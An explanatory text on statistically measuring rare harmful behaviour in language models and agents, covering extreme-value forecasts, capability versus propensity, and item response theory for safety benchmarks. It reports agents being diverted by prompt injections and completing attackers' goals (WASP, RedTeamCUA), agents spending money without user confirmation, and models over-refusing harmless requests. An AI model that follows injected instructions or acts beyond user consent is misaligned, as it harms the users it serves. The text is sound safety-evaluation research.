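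Sampling 10,000 answers to every prompt takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. An answer that the altered model is 100 times as likely to produce counts as one hundredth of an answer. The estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's weights. Each estimate also applies to only one wording of a request, and harmless rewording sometimes changed the estimated probability by several orders of magnitude.

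Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, addressed variation between prompts. Their method estimates how dangerous the worst prompt will be among many more prompts than researchers can test:

1. Estimate the probability p that each test prompt produces the harmful behaviour, even if it has never done so.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p), and keep the ten highest.
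3. Fit a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to rarer prompts, such as the worst one in 100,000.

Suppose that among 1,000 prompts the tenth worst has a probability of 1 in a million and the worst has 1 in 10,000. If we draw the line through only these two points for simplicity, the logarithm of the worst prompt's probability shrinks by a third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The worst of 10,000 prompts would then have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60.

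The method relies on the fact that the upper tails of many distributions follow such a line, a result from extreme value theory (the statistics of record highs and lows). Jones and colleagues tested it on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of settings the figure was 72%, and some misses were very large. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, so the method is more often too cautious than not cautious enough.

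Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. The forecasts also assume that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, which would not hold if users changed their approach after a refusal. Because the line depends on only ten prompts, a different sample can change the forecast considerably.

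A newer method estimates the failure rate on a single prompt from models that fail more often. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri used Qwen 3 4B and a version of it with its tendency to refuse removed. They blended the scores that the two models give each possible next token, using different proportions to produce a series of intermediate models. They then measured how often these blends complied with a harmful request and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the rate, using only blends that complied less than half the time. If a blend with 60% of the original model complies 40% of the time and one with 80% complies 4% of the time, the line predicts 0.4% for the original.

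They tested the method on prompts to which the original model had not complied in 100 attempts. It was as good as direct sampling at identifying the prompts that would succeed at least once in 100,000 attempts, with up to 30 times fewer samples, and it beat importance sampling. This shows that the method can sort prompts by risk, which is easier than estimating each rate accurately. The straight line was observed in one small model, and no theory guarantees that it holds elsewhere. To compare a model before and after an intervention, researchers would need to check that the line fits both versions, since a bend in the line caused by the intervention could be mistaken for a change in the failure rate.

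## Harmless because safe, or harmless because unable

Collecting more responses gives a more precise estimate of a low harm rate but does not show why the rate is low. The small model that gave 4 harmful answers to 200 prompts may have refused nearly all of the others, or it may have failed to understand them, as TinyLlama did with the keyboard pictures.

A harmful outcome requires both the ability to cause it and a tendency to choose it. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model, uses "capabilities" for the tasks a model can complete and "propensities" for the behaviours it may show while completing them. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) points out that tests of propensity often measure capability as well, because some of their situations are harder than others. A weak model that fails in the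 harder situations can get a low harm rate whatever its propensity.

### The harm rate as a product

A simple way to separate capability from propensity is to write

harm rate = a × h,

where a is the chance that the model acts effectively and h is the chance that it chooses harm when it does. Refusing a request or asking the user for permission counts as acting effectively. Writing nonsense or tapping the wrong part of a screen does not.

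| Model | Acts effectively (a) | Chooses harm when acting (h) | Harm rate | Harmful answers in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 2.5% | 2% | 4 |
| B | 10% | 20% | 2% | 4 |
| B after training to follow instructions | 30% | 20% | 6% | 12 |
| B after safety training | 20% | 10% | 2% | 4 |

Models A and B have the same harm rate, but B would be much more dangerous if it were more capable. Teaching B to follow instructions triples its harm rate without changing its choices, and researchers who saw only the harm rate might conclude that the training made B more inclined to do harm. In the last row, safety training halves the chance that B chooses harm but doubles the chance that it acts effectively, so the harm rate does not change. An intervention that damages a model lowers a, the chance that it acts effectively, and can easily be mistaken for safety training.

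A harm rate of zero can come from either factor. Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to 200 prompts but acts effectively on only 20 of them. By the method in the previous section, its harm rate is probably below 1.5%. The chance that it chooses harm when it acts could still be as high as 13.9%, because only 20 answers provide evidence about it.

Someone who plans to deploy a model exactly as it is may not care whether it is harmless because it is safe or because it is unable to do harm, since an agent that cannot make a payment will not make a fraudulent one. But harmlessness that comes from inability can disappear when the developer improves the model or gives it better tools, and an intervention that works on a weak model by making it weaker is no use on a strong one.

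### Phone agents at the moment of decision

*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces PhoneSafety, a test meant to separate safe choices from inability in agents that operate smartphones. Annotators carried out tasks on real Android phones, using more than 130 Chinese apps. From the recordings, the researchers selected 700 moments at which the next action determines whether the interaction stays safe. In one example, a user has asked the agent to download a song, but the app requires a paid subscription first. The safe action is to ask the user before paying, and the unsafe action is to tap the subscribe button. An agent that leaves the page or taps somewhere else spends no money, but has not shown that it recognised the risk.

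At each moment, the agent received the user's instruction, the recent history and the current screen, and chose one action. A program compared that action with a safe and an unsafe reference action, and classified any action that matched neither as doing nothing useful. Two people who independently classified 158 representative outputs agreed on 86% of them. The table shows results for the 684 moments that the program could score, and each agent's success on ordinary phone tasks.

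| Agent | Ordinary tasks | Safe | Unsafe | Nothing useful | Safe when acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.9% | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% | 85.7% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 58.7% | 59.2% | 14.2% | 26.6% | 80.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.0% | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% | 88.0% |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | 52.8% | 15.9% | 34.8% | 49.3% | 31.4% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 48.7% | 37.3% | 24.6% | 38.2% | 60.3% |
| MAI-UI 8B | 48.7% | 17.4% | 28.5% | 54.1% | 37.9% |
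| GELab-Zero 4B | 47.9% | 10.5% | 41.5% | 48.0% | 20.2% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 26.7% | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 66.7% |

AutoGLM 9B acted unsafely in 9.5% of cases, took the safe action in 19.0%, and did nothing useful in 71.5%. On a test that recorded only unsafe actions, it would look 90.5% harmless, second only to Claude Opus 4.6 and slightly better than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which took the safe action in 62.0% of cases.

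When AutoGLM did act usefully, it chose the unsafe action a third of the time (9.5 out of 28.5). If it acted usefully in 70% of cases, about as often as Gemini, and made the same choices, its unsafe rate would be

0.70 × 9.5 / 28.5 = 23%.

This projection assumes that the new actions would resemble the old ones, but AutoGLM's choices varied a lot between types of moment. Of its 65 unsafe actions, 64 came from the 192 moments with a harmful instruction to refuse. It never acted unsafely in the 216 moments that called for the user's confirmation, and it did nothing useful on any of the 77 deceptive screens. If it acted usefully in 70% of each type of moment, with the same mix of choices within each type, its unsafe rate would be about 14%, plus up to 8 points for the deceptive screens, where there is no record of its choices. The 23% is therefore an illustration and probably a little high,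 but even 14% is about one and a half times the measured rate.

Among the eight agents, those that did better on ordinary phone tasks also did something useful more often at risky moments (a correlation of 0.91). Ordinary ability was only weakly correlated (0.24) with choosing safely when they acted. The 95% interval for that second correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, which is too wide to establish that the relationship is weak. *PropensityBench* (2025) also reports a weak correlation, about 0.10, between models' general ability and their safety scores.

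To check whether doing nothing useful reflects inability, Tang and colleagues tested five models on 200 of the moments with the screenshots removed. On average, the models did nothing useful in 77.0% of cases, up from 35.3% with screenshots. Their average unsafe rate fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, so removing the screenshots would look like a large safety improvement on a test that counted only unsafe actions. Kimi 2.5's unsafe rate fell from 25.5% to 10.0%, even though the unsafe share of its useful actions rose from 44% to 59%.

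Agents can also take useless actions for reasons other than inability. When the researchers changed the prompt to let agents act with less confirmation from the user, four of the five models took useless actions more often. Gemini's rate rose by 16.5 points, although its abilities had not changed. The reference actions were also incomplete. AutoGLM asked the user what to do in 31 of its "useless" actions, and counting those as safe would raise its safe rate from 19.0% to 23.5%. The 71.5% figure therefore probably overstates how often AutoGLM was unable to act.

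### Attacks that agents began but did not finish

In longer tasks, an agent may set out to do something harmful and fail halfway. Here it makes more sense to put the choice before the ability:

harm rate = (chance of attempting harm) × (chance of succeeding after an attempt).

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) measured both stages in agents that use websites. It tested them with prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in material the agent reads. Each agent had a simple, harmless task from its user. An attack partly succeeded if a judge model decided that it had diverted the agent from that task, and fully succeeded if a program found that the agent had achieved the attacker's goal. Across the agents and set-ups, attacks partly succeeded in 16.7% to 85.7% of the 84 cases but fully succeeded in only 0% to 16.7%. The table gives some of the results.

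| Agent | Partial success | Full success | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.1% | 1.2% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o with a defensive prompt | 16.7% | 0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 34.5% | 2.4% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, alternative set-up | 53.6% | 0% | 29.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.6% | 3.6% | 60.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 85.7% | 16.7% | 70.2% |

Evtimov and colleagues use the term "security through incompetence" for cases where an agent starts an attack but fails to finish it. Many of the agents diverted from the user's task made mistakes or returned to that task before they could complete the attack. The most capable agent, o1, was diverted most often and also finished the largest share of the attacks it began, about one in five.

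The two GPT-4o-mini rows show how badly full attack success can mislead as a measure of safety. The alternative set-up used different software and relied on training that teaches the model to give web content low priority. No attack fully succeeded against it, but attacks diverted the agent more often than in the original set-up, and it completed only 30% of its users' tasks instead of 75%. The agent had probably become worse at finishing any task, including the attacker's.

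Counting partial successes can also reveal an improvement when full successes are too rare to show one. With the defensive prompt, full successes against GPT-4o fell from one case to none, a change too small to show that the prompt helped. Partial successes fell from 27 cases to 14 (Fisher's exact test, p of about 0.03).

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had seen the same pattern a year earlier in *AgentDojo*. They tested ten models on 629 security cases and found that attacks tended to succeed more often against the more capable ones. They attributed this to weak models often failing at the attacker's goal even after an attack has diverted them. When one goal required two unrelated actions, GPT-4o often completed one but never both. Greater capability did not always mean less security, however. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most capable model when not under attack, and it balanced usefulness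 and security better than GPT-4o.

Later agents were better at completing attacks. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones et al., 2025) tested agents that operate a whole computer. Some agents attempted the attacker's goal in up to 92.5% of cases but completed it less often. When agents had to carry out the whole task themselves, attacks fully succeeded against Claude 4.5 Opus in 83% of cases and against Claude 4.6 Opus in 50%. Claude 4.6 Opus was the more capable model, so its lower rate probably reflects better defences. These rates are not directly comparable with WASP's, but inability was clearly no longer protecting the strongest agents.

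### Separating inability from restraint

Most safety tests for agents do not separate safety from inability. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 40 such tests and found that 24 measure only unsafe behaviour, not useful work. One of these is AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful tasks and counts a failed attempt as safe. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on AgentHarm, and the small model Llama-3.1-8B had the safest score, 0.89 out of 1. Inability may explain part of that score, but it does not guarantee a high one. Mistral-Nemo did slightly worse than Llama-3.1-8B on a test of scientific knowledge and scored only 0.35 on AgentHarm.

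The easiest remedy is to record refusals and failures separately, as PhoneSafety does with its three outcomes. *SafeArena* (2025), a test of web agents, used a judge model to count refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 57.6% of harmful requests, which helps explain why it completed fewer harmful tasks than other models. Qwen-2-VL-72B rarely refused, so its failures on harmful tasks are not evidence of restraint. However, some responses, such as AutoGLM's questions to the user, don't fit any category well.

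Giving credit for attempts, as WASP and RedTeamCUA do, brings the measurement closer to propensity and moves scores further from the floor. Capability still affects the score, because an agent must understand a harmful instruction before it can attempt to follow it. A judge must also recognise the attempt, which is difficult when a weak agent's actions make little sense. Giving partial credit for steps towards a goal is a related scoring method that has its own problems.

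Matched harmless tasks test ability more directly. *Lumen-bench* (2026) pairs each harmful request with a harmless one that needs similar operations, such as paying a bribe and paying an authorised invoice. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed all 110 harmless tasks and made no harmful calls in the paired requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 also made no harmful calls, but it completed only 61 of the harmless tasks. Its result is therefore evidence of safe choices on at most 61 pairs, because it may have been unable to do the harmful task in the other 49. Across all the models, there were 2,733 pairs in which the model completed the harmless task, so inability is unlikely to be a reason to exclude them. The model took the harmful action in 271 of these pairs (9.9%).

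The harmless task has to be as difficult as the harmful one. The users' tasks in WASP were deliberately easy, and GPT-4o completed 82% of them during attacks, but it completed only 19% of ordinary tasks from the same kinds of websites without any attack. According to the detailed records, GPT-4o got lost when pursuing the attackers' goals, but anyone who took the 82% as a measure of its ability would conclude that it could have carried out most of those goals and held back. Failures on harmless tasks also need checking, because some models refuse harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. *Lumen-bench* therefore records refusals, wrong tools and technical errors separately.

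Another approach is to make the test so easy that ability hardly matters. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote simple multiple-choice questions about traits such as risk aversion. Two of the three options appeal to models with opposite tendencies, and the third is a poor choice for either, which helps expose guessing. This brings *a* close to 1, so differences in the answers mostly reflect propensity. However, a model's answer to a simple question may not match what it does in a long, realistic task.

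### Safety conditional on acting

The last column of the PhoneSafety table leaves out the cases where the agent did nothing useful:

safety when acting = safe actions / (safe actions + unsafe actions).

This equals 1 − h, and it describes one agent's propensity on one set of cases well. But using it to compare agents, or one agent before and after an intervention, can be badly misleading. An intervention can change which cases the agent acts on, and the new cases may be more dangerous.

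Suppose a test has 100 easy prompts and 100 hard ones. When a model acts effectively, it chooses harm on 5% of the easy prompts and 40% of the hard ones. An intervention then makes the model better at handling hard prompts without changing these percentages.

| Prompts | Acts before | Harmful before | Acts after | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80 | 4 | 80 | 4 |
| Hard | 10 | 4 | 70 | 28 |
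| All | 90 | 8 | 150 | 32 |

Safety when acting falls from 91% to 79%, although the model's choices on each kind of prompt are exactly as they were. If aᵢ and hᵢ are the two chances for prompt i, the overall value of h is

h = Σ aᵢhᵢ / Σ aᵢ.

Each hᵢ is weighted by the ability aᵢ, so a change in the abilities can change h even if every hᵢ stays fixed. Splitting a whole test's harm rate into a × h therefore does not fully separate capability from propensity unless the model acts on a similar mix of cases each time.

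Clinical trials have the same problem when they measure quality of life among survivors. A drug that keeps very ill patients alive can lower the survivors' average quality of life without making any patient worse off.

The experiment without screenshots shows the effect in real models. Its published results show that safety when acting rose for four of the five models without screenshots, including from 89% to 95% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 86% to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6. The likely explanation is that the models could still act in cases where the written instruction was enough to reveal the risk, and that those cases were easier to get right. Removing the screenshots can hardly have improved their judgement.

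The mix of cases can greatly change a model's measured safety rate. MobileAgent 3.5 was safe in 31.4% of its useful actions overall, but in 80.0% on a subset of 102 moments where both reference actions were taps on well-separated parts of the screen. That subset left out the cases where the agent should have stopped, which MobileAgent usually got wrong. AutoGLM took no useful actions in any of the 102 moments, so its safety rate there is undefined.

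The same caution applies to scores for how dangerous an answer is. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much practical help 12 commercial models gave with chemical and biological harm. They argue that a severity score based only on the answers a model gave when it complied cannot measure risk by itself, and they always report it with how often the model did not comply. When models that resisted attacks well did comply, their help was no less dangerous, so a low harm rate does not show that a model's failures are mild.

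Researchers can limit the selection problem by calculating the result twice, counting every missing case first as unsafe and then as safe. The audit by Wang and colleagues did this for InjecAgent, another test of prompt injections. Only 116 of Llama-3.1-8B's 300 outputs were valid, and it resisted the attack in 31.9% of those. Its resistance over all 300 cases is 12.3% if every invalid output counts as a successful attack and 73.7% if every one counts as safe. That range is too wide to show much about Llama-3.1-8B alone, but it still allows a comparison with o3-mini, which gave 300 valid outputs and resisted in 87.3% of cases. It did better than Llama-3.1-8B however the invalid outputs are counted. The share of valid outputs also tended to rise with a model's capability, so leaving out invalid outputs tends to remove more of a weak model's cases than a strong one's.

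A narrower comparison uses only the cases that the model can act on both before and after the intervention. *Lumen-bench* takes this approach when it compares languages, using only pairs where the model completed the harmless task in both. In the example with easy and hard prompts, this comparison would correctly show no change in the model's choices. But it would also discard the 60 hard prompts that the model has only just learned to handle. Those prompts produce most of the new harm, so researchers should also report the overall harm rate. Each prompt needs several samples, because a model may act on a prompt once by luck.

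Having few missing cases is better still. Liao and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o often failed to reach the page containing the attack, so they added a version of their test that starts each agent on that page. An agent's ability to navigate the website then no longer determines whether it encounters the attack.

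## How item response theory describes precision near the floor

A harm rate weights every prompt equally, even though some prompts elicit harmful answers from almost any model and others from almost none. Item response theory (IRT) describes each prompt separately and estimates a model's underlying trait from its answers to all of them. The standard error of that estimate depends on the model's position on the scale, so researchers can use IRT to calculate how much precision a test loses near the floor.

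### The curve for one item

In the two-parameter model, the probability that a test-taker passes an item is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

The latent trait θ (theta) describes the test-taker. In an exam, θ is ability, and passing means giving the correct answer. In a safety test, researchers can count a harmful answer as a pass, which makes θ the model's propensity to give harmful answers. Each item has a difficulty, b, which is the value of θ at which a test-taker passes half the time, and a discrimination, a, which is how sharply the probability of passing changes around that point.

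Suppose a prompt has b = 0 and a = 1.5. Models with θ at −1, 0 and 1 will give harmful answers 18%, 50% and 82% of the time. With a = 0.5 the figures would be 38%, 50% and 62%, so an answer to that prompt would reveal much less about the model.

The logit of P is a(θ − b). This is the logistic curve used earlier to convert propensities into harm rates, but each prompt now has its own position b and steepness a. If researchers count safe answers as passes instead, θ and b change sign and a stays the same.

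The data don't determine the zero point or the unit of θ. Land and Bikel (2026) explain in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* that the predictions stay the same if you add the same number to every θ and every b, or if you multiply them all by a positive number and divide every a by it. They pull the average θ of their models to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, so a θ of 2 means two standard deviations above the average of the models in the study rather than a fixed amount of ability.

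The one-parameter (Rasch) model gives every item the same discrimination, so an evaluated model's estimated θ depends only on how many items it passes. Among models that took the same test, estimated θ is the raw score on a different scale. The two-parameter model weights each pass by the item's discrimination.

The three-parameter model adds a guessing parameter, c:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

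P never drops below c, however low θ falls. When guesses are spread evenly over four options, c is 1/4, and the equation is the earlier guessing formula with the share of answers known given by a logistic curve. Land and Bikel fixed c at 1/2 or 1/4, depending on the number of options, when they first placed 114 models on a common scale. They then let c vary by item, because a tempting wrong option can push weak models below chance.

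A fourth parameter can lower the top of the curve. Land and Bikel used it to look for questions where models are marked wrong more often as their ability rises. About 95% of their 200 strongest candidates had an incorrect answer key, excluding questions with no clear best answer.

### Information and standard error

Write x = 1 if the model passes an item and x = 0 if it fails. The log-likelihood of that one result is

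x log P + (1 − x) log(1 − P).

As θ increases, P changes at the rate aP(1 − P), and the slope of the log-likelihood works out to a(x − P). Information is the average of this slope squared. The average of (x − P)² is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, P(1 − P), so

information = a²P(1 − P).

An item is most informative when the model has an even chance of passing it. When the probability of passing, P, is close to 0, almost every model in that ability range fails, so another failure does little to distinguish between them. If the items are independent, the total information is the sum of the information from each item, and the standard error of the ability estimate θ is one over the square root of that total.

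The table shows this for 50 identical items with a = 1.5 and b = 0. The last column is for four-option items with c = 1/4.

| θ | Expected passes in 50 | Total information | Standard error | Standard error with guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 28.1 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| −1 | 9.1 | 16.8 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| −2 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 0.44 | 1.3 |
| −3 | 0.55 | 1.2 | 0.90 | 5.1 |
| −4 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 1.9 | 22 |

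The expected passes do not include guessing. The same 50 items measure a model at θ = 0 nearly five times as precisely as one at θ = −3. Matching that precision at θ = −3 would take about 1,150 such items. Guessing reduces precision much further, because a weak model's few real passes are hard to distinguish from its lucky ones. A judge's false positives make a harm rate less precise in the same way. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, c is 0.02, and the standard error at θ = −3 rises from 0.90 to about 1.5.

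These formulas are approximations that work best when a model passes many items and fails many others. A model at θ = −3 has a 58% chance of passing none of the 50 items, so the 0.90 in the table is only a rough guide to how much estimates of its ability would vary.

There is a shortcut for rare passes. When P is small, P(1 − P) is nearly P, and the sum of P over the items is roughly the number of passes, k. If the items are alike, the standard error is therefore about

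1 / (a√k).

For the opening example of 4 harmful answers in 200, with a = 1, the standard error is about 0.5 logits. The 95% interval in logits corresponds to harm rates from 0.8% to 5.2%, almost the same as the ordinary intervals for 4 in 200, so IRT has not made the result more precise.

Precision can also be worse than the shortcut implies. In an earlier example, 4 of the 200 prompts produced harmful answers about 95% of the time and the other 196 almost never did. The expected harm rate is still about 2%, but with a = 1 the standard error is about 2.0 instead of 0.5. Most of the harmful answers come from prompts whose outcome was nearly certain, and such prompts carry little information.

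### Models that fail every item

The maximum-likelihood estimate is the value of θ that makes the observed answers most probable. For a model that fails all 50 items in the table, no such value exists. The probability of 50 failures is 9% at θ = −2, 58% at −3, 88% at −4 and 97% at −5. It keeps rising towards 100% as θ falls, so a lower θ always fits better. A model that passes every item has no estimate either, because a higher θ always fits better.

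The result still limits θ from above, because the chance of failing all 50 items is less than 5% at any θ higher than about −1.9. But the data can't distinguish a θ of −3 from one of −10.

Software may return an estimate even when the data do not identify one. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues instructed models to show various tendencies and estimated how far each one had moved, on a scale designed for values from −3 to +3. When they told OpenAI's o1 to avoid, as strongly as possible, giving opinions on subjects it does not know, the estimate was −13.68, with a standard error of 393.09. They flag this fit as unidentified. Including it lowers the correlation between the instructed and measured levels for o1 from above 0.95 to 0.72.

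A prior solves the technical problem. It is a distribution that describes which values of θ are plausible before the test, and a common choice is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Multiplying the likelihood by the prior gives a curve with a finite peak, even for a model that fails everything. With a normal prior centred on 0 and standard deviation σ, the peak is where

θ/σ² = Σ a(x − P).

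After 50 failures in a row, the estimate of θ is −2.30 if the prior's standard deviation σ is 1, −3.05 if σ is 2 and −3.50 if σ is 3. The answers are the same in all three cases, so the whole difference comes from the prior.

The prior also pulls other estimates towards the average, most strongly where the test provides little information. The table uses the same 50 items and counts harmful answers as passes.

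| Harmful answers in 50 | θ by maximum likelihood | θ with a prior (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | −2.30 |
| 1 | −2.59 | −2.01 |
| 5 | −1.46 | −1.34 |
| 19 | −0.33 | −0.31 |

Suppose a model starts with 5 harmful answers, and one intervention lowers the count to 1 while another raises it to 19. Under maximum likelihood, the two estimated effects are almost equal in size, at −1.13 and +1.14. With the prior, they are −0.67 and +1.03. The prior shrinks the improvement by about 41% but the harm by only 10%, so the harm looks larger than the improvement even though θ has no lower limit. A researcher who switched from percentages to IRT to avoid this asymmetry could reintroduce it by using the software's default prior.

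The prior also reduces the standard error, because it adds 1/σ² to the information. The model with no harmful answers still gets a standard error of 0.48, which makes its estimate look fairly precise. With no items, the standard error would be 1, the standard deviation of the prior.

The prior usually pulls ability estimates towards the average of the models used to estimate the item parameters. If those were mostly large chat models, their average may be a poor guess for an early checkpoint of a small model. Reporting the estimates under both a narrow and a wide prior, along with the raw counts, would show how much the result depends on that guess.

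### Two calibrations of safety benchmarks

Calibration means estimating a and b for each item from the answers of many test-takers. Two studies from 2026 calibrated existing safety benchmarks. Both counted safe answers as passes, so a higher θ means a safer model. Both used the fitted items to build much shorter tests.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), the larger study, tested 192 chat models of about 1 billion to 1 trillion parameters on eight benchmarks with 5,255 items. Each model answered each item once, at a temperature of zero, which removes most of the randomness from its answers. Each benchmark's own judge scored the answers. Since a single model would mostly repeat its answer, P is best read as the share of models with a given θ that would pass.

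They fitted the two-parameter model to each benchmark separately, which gave every evaluated model eight values of θ. For the 134 models with complete scores, they used factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying dimensions that explain the correlations among many measures. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three 77%.

They named the first factor refusal strictness. Three tests of whether models refuse harmful requests lie at one end: HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, which rewrites harmful requests in literary styles. OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful, lies at the other end. Models that did well on HarmBench or SORRY-Bench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. An intervention that makes a model refuse more of everything would raise its scores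 on the first three tests and lower its score on the fourth, so averaging all four would hide much of the change.

The second factor, truthfulness, combines TruthfulQA with Do-Not-Answer, another test of refusing harmful requests. This factor was almost unrelated to refusal strictness. The third, contextual harm, combines AdvBench with Health-ORSC, a test based on health questions. Only these two of the eight benchmarks use string matching to judge responses, so the factor may partly reflect their shared scoring method.

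The number of factors is also uncertain. One standard criterion favoured two, and another did not show a good fit for any number. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat "at least two" as the robust conclusion, which is enough to rule out a single safety score for all eight benchmarks.

They also compared item response models with one to four parameters per item. Fitted discriminations varied about tenfold within every benchmark, which counts against the one-parameter model. By one criterion, the guessing parameter improved the fit only on HarmBench, possibly because the judge sometimes passes unsafe answers on some items, which would put a floor under the pass rate. The one-parameter model did best on seven of the eight benchmarks under a criterion that penalises extra parameters more heavily. With data from only a few dozen language models, it may be the more prudent choice, even if it is less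 realistic.

The second study, *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026), covered six benchmarks with between 100 and 11,435 items. The researchers took results for four of the benchmarks from a public leaderboard, with 77 to 82 models for each, and tested 29 models themselves on the other two. Where the judge had given graded scores, they counted only the highest safety category as safe.

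One of the six benchmarks is the biology part of WMDP. Its questions test hazardous knowledge, so a wrong answer counts as safe. A high θ on that benchmark may therefore mean only that a model knows little biology. Because IRT estimates θ from the scores, it cannot separate inability from restraint if the scoring treats them the same.

Spagliardi and colleagues found that θ ranked the models almost exactly as their raw safety scores did, with rank correlations of at least 0.97 on every benchmark. On Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 human-written attacks, 67 of 77 models had safety scores above 0.95, which leaves little room to tell them apart. Their θ values nevertheless ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. For example, models with scores of 0.957 and 0.999 can be nearly five units apart in θ.

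### Is the spread real?

Much of this spread comes from the change of scale. On 1,000 items, scores of 0.957 and 0.999 correspond to 43 unsafe answers and 1 unsafe answer. Even without IRT, their logits differ by 3.8. The table shows the logits and their approximate standard errors, assuming that the items are equally difficult and a = 1.

| Unsafe answers in 1,000 | Safety score | Logit | Standard error |
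|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 0.957 | 3.10 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.990 | 4.60 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.998 | 6.21 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 6.91 | 1.00 |

The raw counts already show that the models at the two ends of the range differ, since chance would hardly ever turn 43 unsafe answers into 1. Differences among the safest models are much less reliable. Scores of one and two unsafe answers are 0.69 logits apart, but the standard error of that difference is about 1.2, so the ranking of these models would probably change if they were tested again.

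IRT could improve on the raw score if the benchmark had items hard enough for the safest models. Anthropic Red Team has few of these, because nearly all models answered most of its items safely. An item with b = 0 and a = 1 gives less than a hundredth as much information about a model at θ = 6.06 as about one at θ = 0. The difficulty of the hardest items is also uncertain when only a handful of models fail the other items, because there are few failures to compare them with.

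Spagliardi and colleagues used a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for the models' θ values. That prior puts about 12% of models above 1.19, but at least 87% of their models were above that value. A θ of 6.06 should be almost impossible under this prior, so the units of θ are not standard deviations of these models in any ordinary sense.

The prior would also have pulled the highest estimates down. If the model at 6.06 gave one unsafe answer and every item had a = 1, then by the equation for the peak, the fitted curves predict about seven unsafe answers from it. The standard error of its estimate would be about 0.35 with the prior and 1.0 without it. So the true distance between the extremes could be larger than five units, but the data do not measure it well.

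All of this assumes that a and b are known, but they are estimates too, and the usual standard error of θ ignores their uncertainty. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested how stable their estimates were by splitting the models into two random halves and fitting each half separately. On average, the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half kept only 28% of it in the second half on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench.

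This is another case of regression to the mean, and small cohorts make it worse. If an item divides the models perfectly, with every model above some θ passing and every model below it failing, increasing a always improves the likelihood, so the estimate of a diverges to infinity. The estimate of b also diverges if every model passes the item or every model fails it.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore added priors on the item parameters to penalise extreme values, a step known as regularisation. The retained discrimination rose to 68% on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench. Information depends on the square of a, so for a model close to an item's difficulty, an item that keeps 68% of its discrimination has 46% of the expected information. A test made of such items would have a standard error about 1.5 times as large as expected. At 28%, it would be about 3.6 times as large. Spagliardi and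 colleagues also used priors on their item parameters, but their whole cohorts contained 29 to 82 models, at most about half as many as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' cohort.

Errors in the test itself also matter when a few answers determine a model's position. A single wrong verdict from the judge would change the number of unsafe answers from one to zero or two for the model with a score of 0.999, but would hardly affect the model with 43 unsafe answers.

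The published, calibrated version of a test can also be less useful for weak models than the original. Researchers usually discard items that all their models pass or all fail, since these cannot be used to estimate b. Land and Bikel removed 1,685 items, about 8% of their total, for this reason, and many were safety questions that every model answered correctly. An item that every modern chat model passes might still separate two early checkpoints.

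### A propensity is not an ability

IRT was developed to measure abilities, and more ability never makes a correct answer less likely. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues argue that many propensities do not work this way. In one of their examples, a model chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest expected value. A very cautious model takes the first option and a reckless one takes the third, so too much or too little risk aversion leads to the wrong choice.

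Their alternative gives each item a lower limit, b₁, and an upper limit, b₂, and multiplies two logistic curves:

P = A × 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b₁))) × 1/(1 + exp(−a(b₂ − θ))).

The constant A scales the peak to 1, and the curve is steeper for narrow bands. The probability of success is high between the two limits and falls off on both sides. If the upper limit moves to infinity, the second curve disappears and the ordinary two-parameter model remains. An ability is this special case, in which having more of the trait never lowers the probability of success.

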